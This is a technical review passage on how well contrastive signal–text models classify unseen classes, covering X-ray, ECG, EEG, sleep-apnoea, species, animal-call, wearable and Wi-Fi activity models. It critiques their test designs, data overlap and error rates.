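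The same mismatch appeared on seen findings, where the third-placed team had a lower mAP than the winner (0.46 against 0.59) but a higher F1 (0.45 against 0.35). Labels make it possible to choose a good cut-off, but training with them does not guarantee one.

### Had the winning model met the names before?

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) reports that WhyXrayCLIP was trained on 243,334 front-view X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, each paired with its clinical report. Lin and colleagues extracted their 2024 labels from the same collection, adding new findings only after checking that they occurred often enough for a reliable test. Those labels include adenopathy, bulla, infarction, osteopenia and scoliosis, so five of the six findings held out in 2026 appear by name in the reports. WhyXrayCLIP used a large part of the collection, though not all of it, so its training data very probably included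 X-rays paired with these names.

Goitre is the exception because it was not among the 2024 labels, so the reports may or may not mention it. WhyXrayCLIP could also have learned the word earlier, since it began as a general model trained on ordinary images and captions.

The contest's rules allowed this. Dong and colleagues barred teams from training on X-rays labelled with any of the six findings, but let them use medical signal–text models and the names of the diseases. The overview says that the six classes were "strictly excluded from training", but this applied only to their labels, and the X-rays could stay in the PadChest training set. If an X-ray showed only findings outside the list of 30, its labels were all zeros.

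The winner therefore had no labels for at least five of the six findings, but its training data included them and the reports named them. The second and third teams' models had also learned from MIMIC-CXR. An AUROC of 0.81 is evidence that a model can apply what it learned about rare findings from reports to X-rays from another hospital in another country. How often the reports mention each finding also matters, and a later section covers this.

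### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the limbs and chest. In *ETP*, an early attempt to classify ECGs from written disease names, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained an ECG encoder against a fixed text encoder that had already learned from clinical notes. They tested it on PTB-XL, a collection of 21,837 ECGs, using the phrase "this ECG indicates" followed by the name of a disease.

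On average, the results were close to guessing. The average AUROC across PTB-XL's five broad categories was 0.546, with scores ranging from 0.458 for hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) to 0.718 for normal ECGs. On a second collection, CPSC2018, the average was 0.571. Left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, reached 0.813 there, but atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, reached only 0.509.

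Liu and colleagues emphasise the improvement over an untrained model, which they measure partly by accuracy, a misleading measure here. Accuracy for hypertrophy was 86%, even though the model ranked cases slightly worse than chance. Most ECGs do not show hypertrophy, so a model that rarely predicts it is usually right.

The ECG encoder had learned more than these scores reflect. A linear classifier trained with labels on its embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.835 on PTB-XL, so the weakness was mostly in matching the ECGs to the phrases. The reports may be partly responsible. Liu and colleagues note that PTB-XL's reports describe the trace without a final diagnosis, and that 71% were originally in German. If the training pairs came from PTB-XL, the only one of their two collections that they describe as having reports, the training text may rarely have named some of the diseases.

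Later models learned from many more reports. In *Learning ECG Image Representations via Dual Physiological-Aware Alignments*, Pham, Ma and colleagues (2026) used 789,511 ECG–report pairs from MIMIC-IV-ECG, an American hospital collection, and largely followed the data preparation of the 2024 model MERL. Their model, ECG-Scan, reads pictures of ECG printouts instead of the digital signal. In *Information-theoretic Multimodal Representation Learning for Electrocardiogram Signals*, Nguyen, Kontras and colleagues (2026) used 800,035 pairs from the same collection. Their model, MERIT, combines a contrastive loss with reconstruction of hidden parts of the signal.

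Both teams also tested earlier models on PTB-XL, which groups its labels into broad diagnoses, detailed diagnoses, wave shapes and rhythms. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Tested by | Broad diagnoses | Detailed diagnoses | Wave shapes | Rhythms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERL | Pham and colleagues | 0.742 | 0.757 | 0.659 | 0.785 |
| D-BETA | Pham and colleagues | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.661 | 0.886 |
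| D-BETA | Nguyen and colleagues | 0.717 | 0.688 | 0.605 | 0.910 |
| MELP | Pham and colleagues | 0.762 | 0.812 | 0.691 | 0.854 |
| ECG-Scan | Pham and colleagues | 0.772 | 0.767 | 0.651 | 0.840 |
| MERIT | Nguyen and colleagues | 0.766 | 0.776 | 0.669 | 0.828 |
| MERIT's ECG encoder with a linear classifier trained on labels | Nguyen and colleagues | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.878 | 0.980 |

These results are far better than ETP's, and every model recognises rhythms well. The last row shows that, with the same ECG encoder, replacing the written names used as text anchors with trained weights raises scores by 0.15 to 0.21.

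D-BETA's two rows differ by as much as 0.07 for the same model on the same kind of label, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between models from separate papers mean little. Neither team explains the difference between the rows. One possible cause is the wording of the class descriptions, since Pham and colleagues say they may add clinical context to the names. ZETA, covered in a later section, changes the text more thoroughly by replacing the name of a diagnosis with structured observations about the trace.

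All the models do worst on wave shapes. Nguyen and colleagues say that reports name diagnoses such as atrial fibrillation but routinely leave out details of the waveform. If so, contrastive training does little to make the ECG encoder connect those details with words. This is the residual dependence that Mehta and Harchaoui describe, meaning information in the signal that the captions leave out.

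The models' AUROC was about as high for detailed diagnoses as for broad ones, but it was calculated against all other recordings, so it is little evidence of whether the models can distinguish diagnoses in the same category, such as two types of heart block.

The models had not seen the PTB-XL collection or its labels before these tests. Nguyen and colleagues describe the training reports as using the same vocabulary as the tests. Most of the classes were therefore named in the reports but never given as labels, though neither team checked the reports class by class, and some of the rarer detailed diagnoses may not have been named.

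Pham and colleagues also compare ECG-Scan with human readers on a test set called CODE-test. The model had an AUROC of 0.948, against 0.921 for cardiology residents and 0.936 for medical students. This comparison favours the model because human readers answer "yes" or "no", which gives a single cut-off, whereas AUROC measures the model's ranking across all possible cut-offs. Tiu and colleagues declined to calculate an AUROC for their radiologists for this reason.

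### Brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In *EEG-CLIP*, N'dir and Schirrmeister (2025) trained a model, also called EEG-CLIP, on 2,785 EEGs from Temple University Hospital, about half of them normal, and their medical reports. They tested it on another 280 EEGs from the same hospital with four questions. For each question, the model chose between two sentences, such as "This is a normal recording" and "This is an abnormal recording". The table gives its balanced accuracy.

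| Question | Written sentences only | Linear classifier on the same embeddings | Network trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the recording abnormal? | 0.755 | 0.826 | 0.851 |
| Is the patient over 50? | 0.642 | 0.713 | 0.786 |
| Is the patient male or female? | 0.567 | 0.687 | 0.752 |
| Does the patient take anti-epileptic drugs? | 0.532 | 0.633 | 0.685 |

The model did best on the first question, whether the recording is abnormal, which is also the closest to the purpose of the report. Nearly every report has an "impression" section, where the neurologist normally states this. The model learned from thousands of such statements without anyone turning them into labels.

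The question about drugs was even less new to the model. N'dir and Schirrmeister created its labels by searching the reports for three brand names, Keppra, Dilantin and Depakote, which were in the training text. The model still did little better than guessing. This is partly because the signal is difficult to classify, since even a network trained on the labels reached only 0.685. The wording of the two test sentences probably made the task harder. They mention "anti-epileptic drugs", so the text encoder had to connect that phrase with the brand names, and they differ mainly by the word "no".

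## Event names kept out of the captions: apnoea in sleep recordings

The reports in the hospital studies usually named the findings that the models had no labels for, but SleepLM's captions named neither obstructive nor mixed apnoea. The model's success on both is more impressive if it had never seen similar recordings than if it had trained on thousands of them with other descriptions.

### Three kinds of apnoea

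An apnoea is a pause in breathing of at least ten seconds. Sleep laboratories detect it with an airflow sensor at the nose and mouth. To find out which kind it is, they use belts around the chest and belly that measure the effort to breathe. The Wisconsin Sleep Cohort's *Scoring Guidelines* (2021) define three types:

| Type | Airflow | Chest and belly movement |
|---|---|---|
| Central | Stops | Stops |
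| Obstructive | Stops | Continues |
| Mixed | Stops | Stops, then starts again before the airflow does |

The airflow channel looks much the same in all three, so only the belts tell them apart.

Cutting the night into 30-second pieces can hide the difference. Pitkänen, Pitkänen and colleagues (2024) found in *Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events* that most breathing events last 10 to 20 seconds. An event of that length has a one-in-three to two-in-three chance of crossing a boundary between pieces. If the boundary falls in the middle of a mixed apnoea, the first piece may look central and the second obstructive.

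### The recordings and their captions

Xu and colleagues trained SleepLM on 11.1 million of these 30-second recordings, or about 92,600 hours, from a collection of over 100,000 hours. The Sleep Heart Health Study (SHHS) supplied 63% of the recordings and MrOS, a study of older men, 32%. The other 5% came from children and young adults. The model's ten input channels include airflow and both belts, which provide enough information to distinguish the three types.

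A program wrote the captions at three levels. The global level gives the sleep stage and general state, the local level names events with start and end times, and the channel level lists measurements. One caption reports a hypopnoea from 0.0 to 3.9 seconds, an arousal from 3.5 to 8.5 seconds, a second hypopnoea near the end, and a fall in blood oxygen throughout.

The captions also describe blood oxygen, which Xu and colleagues left out of the model's input. To match a caption that describes falling oxygen, the signal encoder has to infer the fall from the breathing and other channels. This probably taught it a lot about pauses in breathing, however the captions described them.

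The captions give the rate and regularity of the movement recorded by the belts, but not its strength. The words "central apnoea" are therefore the clearest sign in the text that the chest has stopped moving. The reconstruction loss may have helped the encoder keep the information in the belt signals that the captions leave out.

### Obstructive apnoeas in the training data

The people who scored the training recordings did mark obstructive apnoeas. PhysioNet's *Annotation files* lists three SHHS codes for breathing events: hypopnoea, obstructive apnoea and central apnoea. The captioning program must have dropped the obstructive label or replaced it with another.

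The recordings of breathing events very probably stayed in the training data. Xu and colleagues describe trimming long waking periods and noise from the start and end of each night, but not removing breathing events from the middle. Their collection averages roughly eight hours a night, which also suggests nearly complete nights, although removing a few per cent would hardly change the average.

Mixed apnoea is a different case because SHHS scorers never labelled it separately. The SHHS scoring manual requires scorers to count mixed apnoeas as obstructive, because earlier data had shown that people could not identify mixed ones reliably. MrOS's *SRC Manual of Operations* (2004) has the same rule, so 95% of the training data had no "mixed" label to withhold.

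Some mixed apnoeas may even have had captions that said "central apnoea". Under the SHHS rules, a pause with no effort except one small breath at the end counts as central. Under the Wisconsin rules, which Xu and colleagues used for the test, the same pause could count as mixed.

Xu and colleagues do not say what the captions called an obstructive apnoea. There are three likely possibilities, and they make the later test harder or easier:

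| Caption in training | Where training moves the recording | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| "No sleep-disordered breathing events were detected" | Towards phrases meaning "no event" | Harder |
| Only the fall in oxygen or arousal that came with it | Away from those phrases | Easier |
| "Hypopnoea" | Towards a related breathing event | Easier still |

One result weakly favours the last possibility. Xu and colleagues added up the events in SleepLM's own captions over five whole nights from SHHS. Those captions can name only two breathing events, hypopnoea and central apnoea, yet they gave 38.0 breathing events per hour of sleep, against 37.5 from the human scorers. Under the MrOS manual, such a count includes all apnoeas and hypopnoeas. If training had taught SleepLM to treat obstructive apnoeas as quiet breathing, its count should have been too low, unless these five people had few obstructive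 apnoeas. An average over five people can also hide errors that cancel out.

Anyone with access to the SHHS recordings could settle the question by running the captioning program on a marked obstructive apnoea and reading the caption. Xu and colleagues at first released only what was needed to run the finished model, but in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they list the captioning program among the parts they have made public.

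### The test and its error rates

For the test, Xu and colleagues used the Wisconsin cohort, which they had kept out of training. It contains 2,570 overnight recordings, according to the Wisconsin Sleep Cohort's *Polysomnography introduction*. For each of the two events, they chose 500 thirty-second recordings that contained it and 500 that did not.

Xu and colleagues made the positive anchor by averaging 30 phrasings, such as "an obstructive apnoea event is detected". The training captions never include "no obstructive apnoea", so they built the negative anchor from 30 ways of saying that no event of any kind occurred, such as "the patient slept without disturbances".

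The paper gives F1 and balanced accuracy but not the error rates behind them. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the two scores are enough to calculate those rates. If r is the share of events found and f is the share of negatives that raise a false alarm, then

balanced accuracy = (r + 1 − f) / 2 and F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f).

Solving for r gives

r = F1 × (1 − balanced accuracy) / (1 − F1),

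and f = 1 + r − 2 × balanced accuracy. The last two columns below come from this calculation.

| Model and event | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Events found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepLM, obstructive | 0.797 | 0.771 | 90% | 36% |
| SleepLM, mixed | 0.782 | 0.818 | 65% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, obstructive | 0.156 | 0.514 | 9% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mixed | 0.334 | 0.483 | 26% | 29% |

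SleepLM's F1 scores for obstructive and mixed apnoea are almost equal, but its errors are very different. It detects nearly all the obstructive apnoeas, with many false positives. It misses a third of the mixed apnoeas, but its detections of them are almost always correct. Both tests used the same negative anchor, so the difference must come from the positive anchors or the recordings. A different cut-off might have balanced the errors better. Xu and colleagues do not report an AUROC for these two events.

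SleepLM's results for obstructive apnoea would also look much worse on an ordinary night, when most recordings do not contain one. If 50 of 1,000 recordings (5%) did, SleepLM would find 45 of them and raise about 340 false alarms, so only about 12% of its alerts would be right.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a weak comparison. It is a general-purpose model from 2025 that newer models have overtaken, and Xu and colleagues gave it each recording as a table of 1,920 rows of numbers. We can infer little from its near-chance scores about what a current model could do, especially one that could plot the signals or run a program to analyse them.

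### Detecting any event could be enough

In the obstructive test, a negative recording only had to be free of obstructive apnoea, so it could still contain a hypopnoea or an arousal. Xu and colleagues point out that this puts SleepLM at a disadvantage, because a recording with some other event is a poor match for "no event at all". They conclude that this makes the high scores even more impressive.

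But the same design also lets a model score well without distinguishing obstructive apnoeas from other events. For example, a detector might flag 90% of recordings that contain any event and none of the others. If 40% of the negatives contained some other event, it would flag 90% of the recordings with obstructive apnoeas and 0.9 × 40% = 36% of the negatives, the same rates as SleepLM.

Xu and colleagues do not report how many negatives contained other events, but 40% would not be surprising. In the five SHHS nights, human scorers marked about 37 breathing events and 23 arousals per hour of sleep, and an hour has only 120 recordings. The Wisconsin participants may have had fewer events. But the Wisconsin Sleep Cohort counts a hypopnoea only if blood oxygen falls by at least 4%, while SHHS scorers could mark one from a 30% reduction in breathing alone. Some Wisconsin recordings with no marked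 event could therefore contain shallow breathing that SleepLM had learned to identify as a hypopnoea.

This explanation fits mixed apnoea less well. If Xu and colleagues chose the negatives in the same way for both tests, many in the mixed apnoea test would also have contained hypopnoeas or arousals, yet SleepLM classified only 2% of the negatives as mixed apnoea. An event of any kind doesn't seem to be enough for SleepLM to match a recording to this name. It may be detecting a complete pause in breathing, for example, which would be enough to score well if few of the negatives contained another kind of apnoea.

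Neither test required SleepLM to choose between "obstructive apnoea" and "central apnoea", so neither could show whether the model had linked a name only to features that all apnoeas share. The distinction matters medically because obstructive apnoea is caused by a blocked airway and central apnoea by a pause in the drive to breathe.

SleepLM's text encoder seems to have learned language only from the captions, which is another reason to doubt that it represents the difference. Xu and colleagues do not mention using a pretrained text encoder, and the encoder's size varies across their three versions of the model. An encoder trained only on the captions would have had no way to learn what "obstructive" or "mixed" means. Both names would be "apnoea" plus an unfamiliar word, and the only apnoea in the captions was central. The unfamiliar words could also have moved the two anchors in arbitrary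 directions, which might help explain why one name produced so many false alarms and the other so few.

To help test whether the word "obstructive" matters, one could replace it with a made-up word or use "central apnoea" as the positive anchor for the obstructive recordings. If either scored about as well as the real name, the result would depend on recognising apnoeas in general rather than on the word "obstructive".

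Xu and colleagues support their interpretation with a UMAP plot of the recordings and texts, in which obstructive and mixed apnoea lie near central apnoea and away from falls in blood oxygen. They conclude that SleepLM has learned a concept that covers both the named and the unnamed types. Together with the scores, the plot is reasonable evidence that the model associates the new names with roughly the right kind of event, but a model that confused all three types would produce a similar plot.

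The signal encoder may still separate the apnoea types better than the text encoder does, because training could push obstructive recordings away from "central apnoea" captions but could not do the same for a name that was missing from the captions. SleepLM could therefore encode the belt information needed to tell the types apart and still match an obstructive recording to the wrong name.

### Why the named event seems harder

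SleepLM scored lower on central apnoea, which its captions named, than on the two types they did not name. For central apnoea, its F1 was 0.510 on SHHS and 0.429 on MrOS, and its balanced accuracy was 0.708 and 0.660 respectively. The tests differ in at least three ways, so these scores do not show that leaving a name out of the captions does no harm.

First, the central apnoea scores appear to come from captions that SleepLM wrote, since the version trained only with the contrastive loss, which cannot write captions, has no scores for these events. Writing "central apnoea" without being prompted is harder than choosing between "an apnoea" and "nothing happened". The balanced accuracies imply that SleepLM found at least 42% of the central apnoeas in SHHS and at least 32% in MrOS. The true shares are higher only if it also raised false alarms.

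Second, half of the recordings in the tests of unnamed events were positive, whereas Xu and colleagues tested central apnoea on samples of 2,000 recordings per cohort that were not balanced by event. Far fewer than half of recordings contain central apnoea, and a smaller share of positives lowers F1. If only 1% of recordings were positive, the error rates calculated above would give an F1 of about 0.39 for mixed apnoea and 0.05 for obstructive apnoea, both below the scores for central apnoea.

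Third, the recordings come from different studies with different scoring rules. A fair comparison would test all three names on the Wisconsin recordings, with the same number of positives and the same negative anchor.

### How far experts agree on the type

Even a perfect model could not match every label, because experts often disagree. Pitkänen and colleagues had ten experts from seven sleep centres score the same 50 overnight recordings. They measured second-by-second agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.21 for obstructive apnoea, 0.12 for central apnoea and 0.05 for mixed apnoea.

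Part of the disagreement concerned when an event started or ended. Agreement on the number of obstructive apnoeas per hour was much better, at 0.94 on a different scale where 1 also means complete agreement. For central and mixed apnoeas it was 0.63 and 0.72. The Wisconsin labels may be more consistent because they come from a single research programme with its own rules.

SleepLM had its higher balanced accuracy on mixed apnoea, the type on which experts agreed least from second to second. This may be because the test mainly measures whether the model detects that breathing has stopped. Experts who disagree about whether a pause is mixed or obstructive would still agree that an event occurred.

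Telling types of apnoea apart is a standard task for detectors built to do it. The detector in *Expert-level probabilistic breathing event detector informs phenotyping of sleep apnea* (Kjaer, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) locates breathing events and classifies obstructive and central apnoeas separately. Xu and colleagues have not reported testing whether SleepLM can distinguish them from written names alone. In their ICML summary, they say more cautiously that it can generalise to "some" concepts it did not explicitly see in training, and that it is not a diagnostic tool.

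## Classes kept out of training altogether: species and human activities

SleepLM very probably trained on recordings of obstructive apnoea, although the captions labelled them as something else. A stricter test removes both the name and the signals of a class from the training data. Researchers have tried this with photographs of species, animal calls and human movement.

### 400 rare species

Stevens, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *BIOCLIP*, continued CLIP's contrastive training on 10.4 million images of animals, plants and fungi, each paired with the organism's name. This produced BioCLIP, the predecessor of BioCLIP 2. To test the model on new species, they chose 400 with at least 30 images each from the about 25,000 that the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists as near threatened, threatened or extinct in the wild, and removed those 400 from the training data. The test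 has 12,000 images, 30 per species, and the model picks one of the 400 names for each image.

BioCLIP picked the right name for 38.0% of the images, compared with 31.8% for the original CLIP and 0.25% for random guessing. Nobody had removed the 400 species from CLIP's web images, and BioCLIP started from CLIP's weights, so some of its ability to recognise them may have come from CLIP. The species were absent only from the second stage of training, which added 6.2 percentage points.

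That gain depended on which names each model was given. Stevens and colleagues gave CLIP common names, such as "black-billed magpie", because they expected it to do best with those. They gave BioCLIP the common name plus the species' full classification. With common names alone, BioCLIP scored 31.6%, no better than CLIP.

Further training can even lower accuracy. When Stevens and colleagues continued training from the same CLIP weights on 2.7 million images of only 10,000 species, accuracy on the rare species fell to 21.3%.

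### What a family or genus adds to a name

A scientific name consists of the genus and the species, such as *Pica hudsonia* for the black-billed magpie. The bird's full taxonomic name, "Animalia Chordata Aves Passeriformes Corvidae Pica hudsonia", lists every level from the kingdom down. Stevens and colleagues trained small versions of BioCLIP on a million images, each version with one kind of name, and another version with a random mix of all five kinds. The table shows their accuracy on the 400 rare species.

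| Name used in the test | Trained on that kind only, 1 million images | Trained on the mix, 1 million images | Trained on the mix, 10.4 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 24.9% | 26.1% | 31.6% |
| Scientific | 22.3% | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| Full taxonomic | 26.6% | 26.7% | 34.1% |
| Scientific and common | 28.0% | 29.5% | 37.0% |
| Full taxonomic and common | 30.4% | 30.9% | 38.0% |

Scores were higher with full taxonomic names than with scientific names in every comparison, whether or not the common name was included. Training on a mix of name types also makes the model less sensitive to which type the test uses. The version trained only on full taxonomic names scored just 10.1% when tested with scientific names.

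BioCLIP's text encoder reads from left to right, so its output for each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. Stevens and colleagues give the example of two ferns, *Onoclea sensibilis* and *Onoclea hintonii*, whose full names differ only in the last word. If *hintonii* were missing from training, the encoder would still process the rest of its name exactly as it does for *sensibilis*. Training has already linked those words with pictures of *Onoclea* ferns, so the embedding of the new name is likely to land near those pictures. The scientific name already includes the genus, but the full name adds the family and the levels above it, which helps most when the genus is also unfamiliar.

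The two ferns' names differ only in the last word, and the model has had no chance to learn what *hintonii* looks like. A common name can help because it often describes the organism. "Black-billed", for example, gives the model information about the bird's appearance that *hudsonia* does not.

The test may not require much skill at telling apart species in the same genus. A model that always found the right genus and then guessed among its k test species would be right 1/k of the time, which is equivalent to getting one species right per genus. Its accuracy would be the number of genera divided by 400. If the 400 species belonged to 200 genera, this model would score 50%, well above BioCLIP. Stevens and colleagues count only whether the first answer is right, so their results do not show how many of BioCLIP's errors stay within the right genus or family.

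BioCLIP's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.9% when Stevens and colleagues replaced each species name with one labelled image, and to 65.7% when they used five.

### BioCLIP 2 had probably seen most of the species

Gu and colleagues report that BioCLIP 2 scores 76.8% on the same test, twice BioCLIP's score. Its 214 million training images cover 952,257 species and other groups. Gu and colleagues removed the test images from the training data but did not exclude the test species. The data include 77% of all threatened species and 82% of near-threatened ones, so BioCLIP 2 had probably trained on other photographs of most of the 400 test species, labelled with their names. Its score therefore mostly measures how well it recognises species it has learned.

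A smaller experiment by Gu and colleagues gives better evidence about absent species. They trained a model of the same size as BioCLIP 2 on BioCLIP's 10.4 million images, which exclude the 400 rare species, and it scored 47.2% on them. Training on the full dataset raised accuracy on those species by 29.6 points, but on North American birds by only 3.7, from 71.2% to 74.9%. Having seen the rare species in training probably explains much of the difference between these gains, although extra pictures may also help less with common birds.

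Gu and colleagues found more structure in the image embeddings as they increased the training data from 1 million to 214 million images. Freshwater fish separated from other fish, although no caption mentioned where they live. Within a species, juveniles separated from adults and males from females. As the data grew, the directions of these within-species differences came closer to right angles with the directions that separate one species from another.

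This last result follows from the contrastive loss. An image's embedding can be written as μ_s + δ, where μ_s is the anchor of its species and δ is the individual's deviation from that anchor. The deviation changes the score for species k by δ · μ_k. If δ is at right angles to every anchor, it changes none of the scores, so removing it would not lower the loss. Gu and colleagues prove a version of this for small deviations, assuming that training has already separated the species well.

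An encoder can therefore keep details that no caption mentions. But Gu and colleagues detected sex and life stage with classifiers trained on labelled images, so they did not test whether the model could detect these traits from words such as "juvenile" or "male".

### Calls from unfamiliar families

Robinson, Miron and colleagues (2024), in *NatureLM-audio*, controlled how closely the withheld animals were related to the ones in training. Their tests use three levels:

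- 200 species, each from a genus with at least 150 training examples.
- 101 species from genera that were missing altogether, in families with at least 250 examples.
- 36 species from missing families, in classes (the level of birds or mammals) with at least 250 examples.

NatureLM-audio is a language model that takes a recording and a written question and writes an answer, rather than comparing embeddings in a shared space, so it tests the same kind of transfer by a different method. It started from Llama 3.1, a general language model whose training text may have mentioned the withheld animals.

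In *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models*, Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the hardest test on NatureLM-audio, using 425 recordings and listing all 40 possible names in the question. The model's F1 was 0.09. Its accuracy was between 60% and 80% on marine mammals and birds of the kinds in its training archives.

Much of the drop came from how the model answered. When Marincione and colleagues reduced the test to the two most common species, the model rarely mistook one for the other but often gave a name that was not on the list. Training on animal sounds had made it worse at following instructions. To repair this, they blended its weights with those of the original Llama model:

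W = W_base + αAB,

where AB is the change that the training on sounds had made to each weight matrix. Setting α to 1 gives NatureLM-audio and setting it to 0 gives back the original. An intermediate value raised F1 on the 40 species from 0.09 to 0.28 without any new recordings. If Marincione and colleagues chose α using the same 425 recordings, the 0.28 is somewhat optimistic, but the two-species test still shows that a model can hear a difference and fail to report it.

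### Snowboarding without skiing on the list

In *SensorLM*, Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025) trained a signal–text model on data from smartwatches and fitness trackers worn by about 103,600 people. Each signal covers a whole day, with 26 measurements per minute derived from heart, movement, skin and altitude sensors. A program generated the captions, which describe trends in the measurements and give the times of activities, sleep and logged moods.

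To test new activities, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate version on data containing only 20 activities. The *SensorLM* preprint (2025) names 19 of them, including skiing, cycling, tennis and Pilates. They then tested the model on nine others:

| New activity | Days in the test |
|---|---|
| Yoga | 879 |
| Dancing | 852 |
| Mountain biking | 673 |
| Snowboarding | 167 |
| Basketball | 127 |
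| Badminton | 109 |
| Calisthenics | 61 |
| Paddleboarding | 51 |
| Racquetball | 19 |

Zhang and colleagues plot the AUROC for each activity and conclude that the model did better on activities similar to one it saw in training. They give the example of snowboarding, which is similar to skiing.

However, these results come from a test that contained only the nine new activities. Snowboarding days had to score higher for "snowboarding" than days of yoga or dancing, but the test had no skiing days to confuse them with. A model that recognised only "some kind of winter sport" could do very well on snowboarding. An AUROC for each activity also does not show which activities the model mistook for each other.

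The full SensorLM model, trained on all the activities, is a useful comparison. Balanced accuracy here is the share of days in each class that the model classified correctly, averaged over all the classes.

| Choice | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 activities | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Hiking, mountain biking, skiing or snowboarding | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
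| Four kinds of gym cardio | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Indoor, outdoor, water or winter sports | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Cardio or strength exercise | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Locomotion or stationary exercise | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The captions name specific activities, such as "Outdoor Bike", and probably never contain phrases like "water sports". The broad categories in the last three rows would then be concepts the model had never seen named, although it had trained on days of swimming and kayaking. With four choices, it did clearly worse on the broad categories than on the specific activities.

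One possible reason is that SensorLM's text encoder, like SleepLM's, appears to have learned language only from the captions. If so, it had little chance to learn that swimming is a water sport or that snowboarding resembles skiing. That would make the good result on snowboarding harder to explain. The broad categories may also be difficult because they group activities that produce very different signals on a watch.

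### Movements that disturb Wi-Fi

A person moving through a room changes how Wi-Fi signals travel between a transmitter and a receiver. In *Zero-Fi*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a signal encoder to match these changes with written descriptions of activities. They combined two public datasets with 75 activities in total, left seven random activities out of training, and repeated this six times. At test time, the model chose among the descriptions of the seven activities left out.

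Shen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 69.6% after dropping the best and worst of the six results. Guessing gives 14.3%, and two earlier systems built for the same task scored 26.8% and 23.9% on the same splits.

The wording made a large difference. Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT expand each activity's name into a description of how the head, arms, hands, torso and legs move. "Answering the phone" and "combing hair" have little in common as phrases, but both involve raising an arm towards the head. With the plain names, accuracy fell to 48.5%. In Ghosh's test on movement sensors, descriptions also helped, but only if they were distinctive.

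These descriptions contain more than a name would. Shen and colleagues showed ChatGPT images or videos of an activity when these were available, and they describe doing this for the datasets' activities in general. Someone adding a new activity might therefore need to film it first, even if they did not need to record any Wi-Fi signals.

The people and rooms were also the same in training and testing, so 69.6% measures only transfer to new activities. Shen and colleagues do not name the activities in each group of seven or report which ones the model confused. Seven activities picked at random from 75 will often include few that closely resemble each other, and the 68 activities used in training were not among the possible answers.

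### How much accuracy drops

Two of these studies give scores for both familiar and absent classes, and Zero-Fi gives only the score for absent ones.

| Model | Familiar classes | Absent classes | Accuracy from guessing among the absent classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | 72.1% correct (525 birds) | 38.0% correct (400 rare species) | 0.25% |
| NatureLM-audio | 60–80% correct (marine mammals and birds) | F1 of 0.09, or 0.28 after blending (40 species) | 2.5% |
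| Zero-Fi | Not reported | 69.6% correct (7 activities) | 14.3% |

BioCLIP's accuracy is 34 points lower on the withheld rare species than on the birds, but not all of that drop comes from withholding them. The original CLIP, which had neither group removed from its training data, also did worse on the rare species (31.8%) than on the birds (49.9%), so the rare species seem to be harder even when they aren't withheld. BioCLIP's extra training added 22 points on the birds and only six on the rare species, which is better evidence than the 34-point drop that seeing a species in training matters. For NatureLM-audio, the size of the drop is unclear because accuracy and F1 are different measures and because the model kept giving answers that were not on the list.

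The number of possible answers matters even more when comparing studies. Suppose BioCLIP ranks ten wrong species above the right one for some image. The full test counts that as an error. But if the model had to choose only between the right species and six others picked at random, it would answer correctly about 86% of the time, because none of those ten would be among the six. Zero-Fi's 69.6% with seven choices is therefore not a stronger result than BioCLIP's 38.0% with 400.

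Measuring the drop properly would require training a model twice, once with a class and once without it, and testing both versions on the same signals. Zero-Fi's design comes close. Shen and colleagues used six random splits, and an activity left out of training in one split was usually included in the other five. If they had also set aside some recordings of every activity for testing, they could have compared the model's accuracy on the same recordings with and without training on each activity.

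## How far success depends on what was in the training data

Training a model with and without each of thousands of concepts, on hundreds of millions of images, is too expensive. Some researchers have instead counted how often each concept appears in the training data of existing models. Others have removed whole groups of images and retrained.

### Counting 4,029 concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests of image models. They took the class names of 17 classification datasets and the nouns in the captions or prompts of ten other tests. They then counted each concept in collections of image–text pairs, in three steps:

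1. Search the captions for the concept's words. For a name with several words, find the captions that contain all of them.
2. Run an image-tagging model, RAM++, over the images and count those it tags with the concept at a confidence of at least 0.7.
3. Keep only the pairs that pass both tests.

The third step matters because web captions often describe something other than the picture. In LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, the caption and image shared none of the concepts in 5% of pairs. In YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo site Flickr, they shared none in 36% of pairs.

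Across ten CLIP models, accuracy on a concept rose by a roughly constant number of points each time its count grew tenfold:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(count).

The same pattern appeared when the models matched images to captions, and less clearly in 24 models that generate images. The table gives average accuracy for four CLIP models with the same type of image encoder. The number in each collection's name is its approximate size in millions of pairs.

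| Pairs containing the concept | CC-3M | CC-12M | YFCC-15M | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 16.5% | 20.8% | 51.8% |
| 1–10 | 12.0% | 25.6% | 25.1% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 17.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 57.1% |
| 100–1,000 | 27.5% | 45.7% | 38.7% | 61.3% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 39.2% | 57.1% | 46.0% | 70.7% |

### What ten more points would cost

In the LAION-400M column, accuracy rises by 18.6 points from the second row to the last. The number of examples of a concept increases tenfold three times between those rows, so accuracy rises by about 6.2 points for each tenfold increase, or about 1.9 points for each doubling.

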